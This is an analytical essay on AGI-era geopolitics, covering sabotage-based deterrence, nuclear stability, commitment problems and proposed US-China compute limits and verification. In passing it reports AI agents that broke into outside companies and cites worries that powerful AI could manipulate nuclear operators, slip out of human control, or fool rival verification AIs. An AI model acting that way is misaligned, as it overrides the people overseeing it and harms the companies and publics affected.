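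Suppose the leader has enough computers to run 100 million automated researchers, spread evenly over ten sites, and an attack destroys eight of them. The leader can still run 20 million. Once the model has been trained, its weights can be stored at all ten sites, so destroying the site where it was trained achieves very little. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres produce too much heat to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of replacement chips for months or years. Both points seem right for now, but they are less reassuring if the surviving computers are enough to design a decisive weapon.

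According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM requires a project to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but insecure enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states protected their projects too well against hackers, rivals could be left with only missiles to threaten them with, which would be far more dangerous. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose first recommendation is to lock down the laboratories.

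#### Poor intelligence

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would misread one another. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. DeepSeek's cheaply developed model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. States could also spread false information about their progress, and an agent monitoring a laboratory can also steal its secrets.

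Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each government thinks the other is about to attack its data centres and therefore attacks first. Even without a spiral, the risk of a mistake would accumulate over time. If the United States and China each had a 5% chance every year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for superintelligence, the chance of at least one mistake in five years would be about 40%. The country attacked might forgive a mistaken cyberattack on a training run, but probably not a missile strike.

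Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence about rivals makes conflict more likely, but say that the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM's inspections would reduce it. They are partly right, because states have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone names or organises it. But MIRI's essay points out that the argument is circular, since rivals are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

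#### Escalation

The threat of retaliation could also deter sabotage. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think China might risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case its threats of sabotage would be empty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments see what superintelligence could do. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, though the target country might well regard it as an attack on its largest companies.

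Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation. As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that giving up an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well try. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Even if rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it, it is worth 20 on average, which is more than it costs, so the state goes ahead. Unless its leaders disliked risk or feared something worse than losing the project, the state would give up only if rivals had more than a 90% chance of stopping it.

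Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less provocative methods. They concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This concession is important because Russia is the state best able to destroy the United States.

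RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. If an attack on data centres would achieve little, a rival has less reason to attempt one. This should work well if the rival thinks it can tolerate an American lead. But if it expects the lead to be decisive, it might respond to resilient data centres by attacking something else.

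### Gradual and abrupt gains

Whether a country could tolerate a rival's lead in AI depends largely on how suddenly AI's benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine two nations, one permanently behind the other. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the other can attack the leader's AI or wait. In their first case, AI improves gradually as a country spends more on it. In the second, it improves abruptly, and a small lead quickly becomes decisive.

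Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weaker state would lose 30 units by attacking and that the attack has a 70% chance of working. If the leader's gains are gradual, the weaker state might expect to lose 10 by waiting, because it would have time to adapt, build more missiles or copy what the leader had done. An attack would prevent a loss of only 7 on average, less than the 30 it would cause. If the gains are abrupt, the state might expect to lose 60 by waiting, and an attack would prevent an average loss of 42, which is more than 30.

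The weaker state would not know in advance which case it was in. With these numbers, it would attack if it thought the chance of abrupt gains was above about 66%. Pruet and colleagues observe that a nation's belief that it has time to respond is itself stabilising. Public predictions that a few months' lead will decide everything could therefore raise the risk of an attack, whether or not they are true.

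They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at the rest. A model that could locate every submarine would frighten a nuclear power as much as superintelligence would, even if it were no better than today's models at most other tasks.

Better planning could also bring abrupt gains. In some military plans, a move that looks attractive turns out badly several decisions later. If the harm appears only at the tenth decision, an AI that can look nine decisions ahead makes the move, while one that can look eleven ahead avoids it. A modest increase in computing power could then produce a sudden military advantage.

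Assuming that one nation is permanently behind may overstate the appeal of a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal a model if it wanted to. A government that can catch up or steal a model has less need to attack. Good security at the leading laboratories would remove theft as a less violent option, so the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants could make a preventive attack more likely.

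### The "suicide region"

Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. The finance scholar Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no similar fear slows the race to AGI. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability $\pi$ and brings a gain of $V$. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker $D$. Preparing the strike costs $I$, and a state that waits keeps what it has, which counts as zero. Striking is worthwhile when $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$ is above zero, or when

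$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

For AGI, $\pi$ is the chance that the system is safe, $V$ is what the winner gains and $D$ is the cost of a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the first state to deploy AGI can expect $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$. The other state can expect $-(1-\pi)D$, because the disaster would hit it just as hard. The term containing $D$ is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

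$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

With $D$ at 100 and $I$ at 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance of success, $\pi$ | A nuclear first strike pays if $V$ is above | Deploying AGI first beats going second if $V$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the nuclear column, improving counterforce enough to raise the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 90% lowers the threshold by a factor of more than eight, although retaliation would be as terrible as before.

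Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 50 and a 50% chance of success, the state that deploys first can expect to lose 26, and the state that goes second 50. Each would rather go first, though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster were ten times worse, the region would cover prizes from 2 to 1,002, and the states would race just as hard.

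The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose a government gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. The threshold falls to −15, so the government would deploy first to prevent the rival's version, even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

The result depends on the assumption that waiting buys no safety, because the rival will deploy anyway and the disaster will be just as likely. Tan's nuclear comparison assumes the opposite, that nothing terrible happens to a state that waits. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state holds back. The AGI threshold becomes

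$$V > \frac{I + (1-r)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.5, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if there is a 90% chance that it will, 52 if there is a 50% chance, and 102 if it would certainly hold back too. Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the threshold six times as high. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably choose restraint if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. They model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes the race is already under way.

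The suicide region also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Tan suggests that the winner could share the prize, which would make losing less frightening. With $\pi$ at 0.5 and the same costs, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of the prize to eliminate the suicide region, and a winner may be unwilling to give up that much.

Tan's model is about deploying AGI, and neither state has the option of bombing the other's data centres. But his formula for a nuclear strike can show what happens when a state no longer expects to be safe if it waits. If waiting would cost it $W$, and $D$ covers everything it would lose in a failed strike, the threshold becomes

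$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D - W}{\pi}$$

With a 50% chance of success, the threshold falls from 102 to zero as $W$ rises to 51. Beyond that point the state would strike even if success only returned it to its present position. Doubling the cost of retaliation would raise that point to 101, so Aschenbrenner's nuclear threats could still protect the data centres from a rival that was only moderately afraid. They would be much less effective against a rival that expected to lose everything, unless the leader could also convince it that waiting was safe.

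## Would a state in the lead leave its rivals' deterrents intact?

How desperate a rival becomes depends on what it expects the leading state to do with its lead. Aschenbrenner said governments would need to maintain mutually assured destruction with Russia, China and North Korea. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the leading state could probably "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent".

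These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the United States could disarm Russia but chose not to, there might be no war, but MAD would be over, because Russia could no longer count on being able to destroy the United States. Russian threats would carry less weight even if every missile was still in its silo. To maintain MAD, the leader would have to avoid developing the ability to disarm its rivals, or let them find ways to counter it.

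### If deterrence holds, and if it breaks

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think that whether the leading state leaves its rivals' deterrents intact matters more than who wins the race to AGI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), they consider two possibilities.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the country that wins the race to AGI will win more wars but will not rule the world. Nuclear powers generally do not use or threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with the stronger conventional forces can expect to win. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans to risk a Russian nuclear strike. A country with AGI could start many more such wars while avoiding any invasion of a nuclear-armed state. If China won the race, the United States would probably be unable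 to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea, but could still protect its own territory.

The United States has far more economic power than Russia or North Korea, but it has not been able to impose its will on either over issues their governments consider vital. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic power. He argues that the side that cares more and will take greater risks usually wins disputes between nuclear states.

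Goldstein and Salib expect that if AGI makes nuclear deterrence ineffective, the leading state will be able to demand tribute or annex territory. They are unsure that AGI can do this, partly because nuclear weapons are simple devices that nobody can hack directly. But fear that it can could lead states to let more people order a launch, or to build systems that fire automatically unless somebody regularly sends a coded signal to stop them. A weak state could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory. No missile defence could prevent that, because the weapons would never leave the ground.

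The last idea is weaker than it sounds, because in studies of nuclear winter the cooling comes mainly from the soot of burning cities, and exploding a stockpile in a remote place would burn very little. Radioactive fallout would be a more plausible threat. The broader argument still holds up well, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to take these risks even if the country about to disarm it is a well-intentioned democracy.

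### Reasons to hold back

The leading state would have to fear a failed strike, since it could not rehearse the attack and a single surviving submarine might destroy dozens of cities. It might also see no need to risk a strike if its lead were growing, because it would be in a stronger position the next year without attacking anyone.

A country whose lead is shrinking may feel it has to act soon. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months. He thought it might be about 18 months if Chinese developers stopped "distilling" American models (training their own models on the output of American ones). That would still be less than the two years Aschenbrenner wants.

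Leaving rivals' deterrents intact also makes the leading state safer, because a Chinese government that feared losing its missiles would be more likely to launch them on a false alarm.

The moral and legal limits on attacking a rival's deterrent might weaken. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and American leaders in the 1940s found the idea of a surprise nuclear attack repugnant. But much of that repugnance comes from the number of people such an attack would kill. If drones could disable missiles in their silos without killing anyone, lawyers and voters would find the attack much easier to accept.

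Allies might object, for selfish reasons, to the leading state disabling its rivals' deterrents. Japan, South Korea and Poland would be obvious targets for any weapons that survived a failed strike. Britain and France would also worry that technology that could find Russian submarines could presumably find theirs. Aschenbrenner hopes that partners in a joint project, modelled on the Quebec Agreement, would provide "helpful checks and balances" on how the United States used superintelligence. The original agreement is not an encouraging precedent, though, because Congress soon shut Britain out.

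### Reasons to escape

Mutual assured destruction has never been popular with the people it protects. When President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in March 1983, he asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" A president would have a hard time explaining to voters why he or she had refused a working shield and kept American cities vulnerable to Russian missiles on purpose.

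Officials accept vulnerability mainly because they see no acceptable alternative. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) argues that the United States cannot defeat its nuclear-armed enemies "at an acceptable price" if they use nuclear weapons on a large scale, and must therefore deter them. If AI reduced the expected losses enough, this argument for deterrence would no longer hold.

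The leader might also end MAD without deciding to. Dan Hendrycks told Lawfare that a superintelligence could produce a good defence against ballistic missiles, which might look stabilising but would be "totally destabilizing" because it would remove the other side's second strike. Even if American officials wanted to find only North Korea's launchers, the satellites they built would also pass over China, and the software could be retrained on pictures of Chinese launchers. The United States already plans to target rivals' nuclear forces, so a general could use AI to improve those plans without a new policy.

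Leaders also change. Suppose each new American government has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to leave rivals' deterrents alone, and one takes office every four years. The chance that ten governments in a row keep the promise is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A rival planning for the next 40 years would therefore expect somebody to break it.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain clear military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to be winning.

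In January 2025, Amodei (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also lose without any clear moment that justified a nuclear response, for example if a rival took it over through surveillance and propaganda. He was unsure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons even against an invading swarm of drones.

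In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies should stay ahead in AI. He compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants a coalition whose members share chips, defend one another and deny chips to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would try to attract other countries until, ideally, the whole world had joined. Anthropic likewise wrote in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI.

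Amodei argues for superiority and containment, not for disarming Russia or China. But he wants a coalition strong enough to limit what autocracies do with AI, and their nuclear weapons are one of the main obstacles to that.

### Would the end of MAD be good?

The best argument for removing rivals' deterrents starts from the danger of MAD. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk over ten and a half years would be about 10%. Ending MAD would then be worth a one-off 10% risk of disaster if the danger afterwards was close to zero. It would have other benefits too, because deterrence protects aggressors as well as their potential victims. Russia's arsenal, for example, limited how far other countries would go to help Ukraine. Billions of people in countries without nuclear weapons could also die in a war between the superpowers, though they never agreed to live under this threat.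 A leader that disarmed everyone and then left other countries alone would free these people from it.

This argument works only if the leader stays benign once nobody can resist it. The best reply is that such power would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and whoever controlled the leading country's AI would hold it. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, writes that those with superintelligence could crush dissent and lock in their rule, and that anyone would struggle to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can correct its mistakes. Leaving rivals their own nuclear weapons is a crude way to preserve some variety of values.

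Amodei also worries that democracies could turn AI on their own people. Armies have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some will refuse to fire on fellow citizens, but a handful of people might be able to control an army of drones. He compares AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wants a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and perhaps oversight of weapons by branches of government other than the executive. These protections are sensible for Americans, but they would do much less for people in a disarmed country, who have no vote in American elections and could not easily sue in American courts.

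A more basic objection does not depend on the leader's character. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against America's own interests. He thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it first could leave every government powerless. Amodei also takes the risk of losing control seriously, but hopes a lead would give democracies time to be careful.

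The choice would be hard even if a country could safely end MAD overnight. If nuclear war under MAD and permanent tyranny under a single leader each had a 1% chance of happening every year, the choice would depend on which was worse. Nobody can estimate either chance with much confidence, but the danger of the transition is easier to judge. Rivals that saw their deterrents failing would probably take precautions that made an accidental launch more likely, so trying to end the risk of nuclear war could first greatly increase it. This is a strong reason to keep MAD for as long as rivals can still react.

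### Why a promise would be hard to believe

Aschenbrenner would try to avoid this danger with a deal. He told Patel that once it was clear the United States would win, the country would promise China respect, a share of the benefits and a "slice of the galaxy", and would not use superintelligence against it. Patel wondered whether such a promise could be credible. Aschenbrenner answered, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," and they moved on.

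Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would spare them both the losses of war. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which showed that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides know all the facts.

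Suppose two states can divide benefits worth 10 this year and 200 over the next twenty years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 20 from the war whoever wins. Each expects 85 from fighting and 105 from an equal split, so both prefer the split.

Now suppose that by next year one state's AI will have cut the other's chance of winning to 5%. Fighting then would leave the weaker state 10 worse off on average (5% of 200, minus 20), so it would have to accept whatever the leader offered, even nothing. The leader can promise it half of the 200, but could break that promise next year without penalty. The leader can guarantee only this year's 10, much less than the 85 the weaker state can expect from fighting now. The weaker state therefore fights now, although both states would have done better if it could have trusted the leader's promise.

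Nuclear weapons change this result by making war far more destructive. If each side would lose 100 in a war, the weaker state would expect only 5 from fighting now and would settle for this year's 10. It would stay at peace during the transition and then be at the leader's mercy. Real governments also have options between war and surrender, including the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib describe.

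A slower shift in power would help because each year the weaker state would still be strong enough to insist on a tolerable bargain, but Aschenbrenner expects a fast shift.

### The view from Beijing and Moscow

Russian and Chinese officials already see American defences as preparation for attack. In a joint statement in May 2025, the two governments called Trump's planned missile shield "deeply destabilizing". They complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons and would encourage developing ways to destroy missiles before launch.

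Russia has a particular grievance about the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when Russia was weak. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1972, and it kept both countries vulnerable by strictly limiting their missile defences. In March 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including the Avangard glide weapon, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. American officials said their defences were aimed at countries like North Korea and Iran, and were far too small to stop a Russian attack. They were right about the size, but Russia was planning for what the United States might build later.

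Putin had also told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Few people in Washington would rely on that offer, and people in Moscow might be similarly wary of an American one.

China's complaint is mainly about exclusion. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Amodei's coalition would look like one from outside. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) discusses his June essay alongside a US Commerce Department order, issued the next day, that required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the order that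 the United States might withdraw shared benefits overnight.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also describes a stronger version of his position, in which autocracy becomes an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. That idea would alarm Beijing more than export controls. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. A Chinese leader could not know which view a future American president would hold.

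These are mostly public statements, which governments write partly for effect. Russia and China would object to an American lead even if they privately thought their deterrents were safe.

### Possible remedies

A leading state can make its assurances more believable by giving things up before it pulls ahead, since it cannot easily take them back. It could share technology that makes retaliatory forces harder to destroy, such as better decoys or more secure communications. Reagan tried something similar at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when he offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. A rival today would also suspect that any shared technology contained a hidden weakness. For the United States, helping China hide its submarines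 would be inconsistent with restricting China's access to chips.

Limits on computing could slow the shift in power. Aschenbrenner suggested allowing China a fixed ratio of computing power, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". A cap on China's computers would reassure the United States, but China would need a cap on American ones. The opposing AIs would help only if neither could fool the other, which is doubtful if one side is far ahead.

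Allied vetoes would work best if the allies controlled something the leader needed. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to cut off supplies if the United States prepared to disarm a rival. They would lose this leverage once American robots could build everything at home, which is also when the United States would be most capable of disarming a rival.

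The leader could also choose not to track its rivals' submarines. During the Cold War, some specialists proposed sanctuaries where neither navy would hunt the other's missile submarines. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, instead included attacks on Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war. Today, Russia and China could partly verify a sanctuary by watching for American submarines, seabed sensors and fleets of drones in their home waters. They could not verify what the United States had learned by using software to analyse data collected elsewhere. But if tracking required a huge fleet, its appearance would give them some warning before the danger became acute.

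Rivals can do a lot to protect their deterrents without trusting anyone. Amodei advises nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents against powerful AI, but warns that nobody knows which defences will work. Russia and China can do the same, often with simple technology. North Korea has fewer weapons, less room to hide them and less money, so its deterrent would depend most on American restraint.

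## Could rivals agree on limits instead?

The United States and China could agree to slow or stop work on superintelligence before either pulled ahead. Neither would then need to attack the other's data centres or rely on promises from whichever country built it first. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse. In Situational Awareness, he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" and points to the record of climate treaties, which he thinks deal with a much easier problem.

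### Breakout

His main reason is breakout, a sudden dash past an agreed limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. He told Patel that nuclear arms control worked because it cut warheads from about 60,000 to about 10,000, a level at which cheating was pointless. If one side built another 10,000, the other could still destroy it. If a rogue state built its first bomb, the superpowers would still have thousands. But a ban on all nuclear weapons would be fragile, because the first country to break it would have a monopoly.

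Aschenbrenner thinks a pause just short of superintelligence would be as fragile as a world without nuclear weapons. He described the temptation each side would feel as "If we can get three months ahead, we win." He would therefore offer China a deal only when both governments could see that the United States and its allies were going to win.

Suppose both sides stop at the same point and one of them cheats. Its lead is roughly

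$$L = t_d + t_r$$

where $t_d$ is the time the other side takes to detect the cheating and $t_r$ the time it takes to restart its own project. If each takes a month, the cheat gains two months. That would not be enough to win if a decisive lead takes three months, but there would be little room for error. If a decisive lead takes two years, even yearly inspections might be enough. Aschenbrenner is fairly confident that two years would be decisive, but says only that a lead of months plausibly could be. His case against an early agreement depends on the less certain claim.

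The history only partly supports him. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and most of the cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the deepest cuts did follow one side's defeat. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already limited missile defences in 1972, before either had one that worked well, and banned a whole class of missiles in 1987.

He also cites the air force that Germany built in the 1930s, when its neighbours had few modern aircraft. The Treaty of Versailles had banned a German air force, but Allied inspectors left in 1927 and Hitler announced the new force in 1935. Britain and France knew about the breach and did not stop it, so better detection would not have helped much.

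Patel had once debated a similar problem with Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb. Rhodes thought that if a country started building bombs in a disarmed world, the others would have about six months to agree on an invasion. Patel had doubted this, but he thought AI might be easier to police because data centres are exposed.

### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive, and assumes that governments know this and put their own survival first. But it reaches the opposite conclusion, that winning the race to build superintelligence is worth much less than it seems. The paper argues that rivals would have good reason to attack whoever was building something so powerful. Losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to an enemy, and whoever did control it could overthrow the winner's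 own government.

They call the result a trust dilemma. With their illustrative numbers, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by copying the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

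$$10q > 2q + (1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

That 11% depends heavily on the zero in the table, which makes holding back alone only one point worse than an all-out race. Aschenbrenner thinks holding back alone could mean permanent defeat, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state would regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If holding back alone scores −100, a state needs to be 93% sure that its rival will hold back too. But if an all-out race is nearly as bad, at −90, the figure falls to 56%. The argument for restraint therefore depends on how much worse defeat would be than a race.

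Katzke and Futerman use an example to show what inspections would have to achieve. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops, so it goes ahead. Inspections that reduced the 20% to 5% would make stopping the safer choice, even though some doubt would remain.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then adjust them:

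| Outcome for one state | Advocates' view | Adjusted | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | Cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | Theft and sabotage make a decisive lead hard to gain |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | A race raises several risks of catastrophe |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Racing alone drops from the best outcome to the second best, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They also admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement.

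They argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing down.

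Arms treaties are rare even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman cite an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which is that an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would rule out a treaty on AI in general, because armies and businesses use AI for so many purposes. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect, because it would stand out from ordinary AI and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet.

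That distinction is hard to draw in practice. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots, and when they train a new model, they may not know whether it will be a slightly better assistant or something far more powerful. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

### What inspectors would count

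The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, each of which would check the other for itself. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone could use to train a new model:

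| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No restriction |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |

DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so nobody could legally train even a model that size again. People could keep using existing models.

Because inspectors can count chips but cannot see operations, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored building. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach it in 28 hours, and could do a hundred times that many operations in four months.

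Finding existing chips would be one of the hardest parts of the plan, since smugglers have allegedly sent servers holding about 60,000 of them to China. Scher and colleagues want governments to search for chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

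Inspectors would at first need continuous access to the data centres to check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

The plan also bans research on better training methods. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, then after four years a run of $10^{24}$ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about $8 \times 10^{25}$ today. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

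This part of the plan is weaker than when it was written, because AI models now do a growing share of AI research and the agreement would let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can automate much of this research, inspectors would also have to control what people use existing models for, which would be far more intrusive.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would also give up the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Because the chips would still exist, a country that expelled the inspectors might quickly break the limits. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues chose a milder plan partly because it seemed more politically realistic.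 They would respond to open violations with diplomacy, then sanctions, then unspecified means of disrupting the project. This last resort is close to deterrence by sabotage, except that the parties would have agreed on the limit beforehand.

Aschenbrenner's objection is strong against a halt that leaves the chips intact, but much weaker against one that dismantles them. Scher and colleagues say neither government currently has the will for their version, and they suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency.

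Others would settle for slower progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, be "radically transparent" about their work and spread AI's benefits widely. He calls this Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

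The two governments have agreed on much less:

| Date | Agreement | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Yes |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | No |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement at a summit in Peru. It was a political declaration with no inspections. Both governments also gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

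The next step came almost two years later, in September 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, during trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". At a White House summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which covers all kinds of AI.

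They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would count. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July would be an obvious test case. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either side could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

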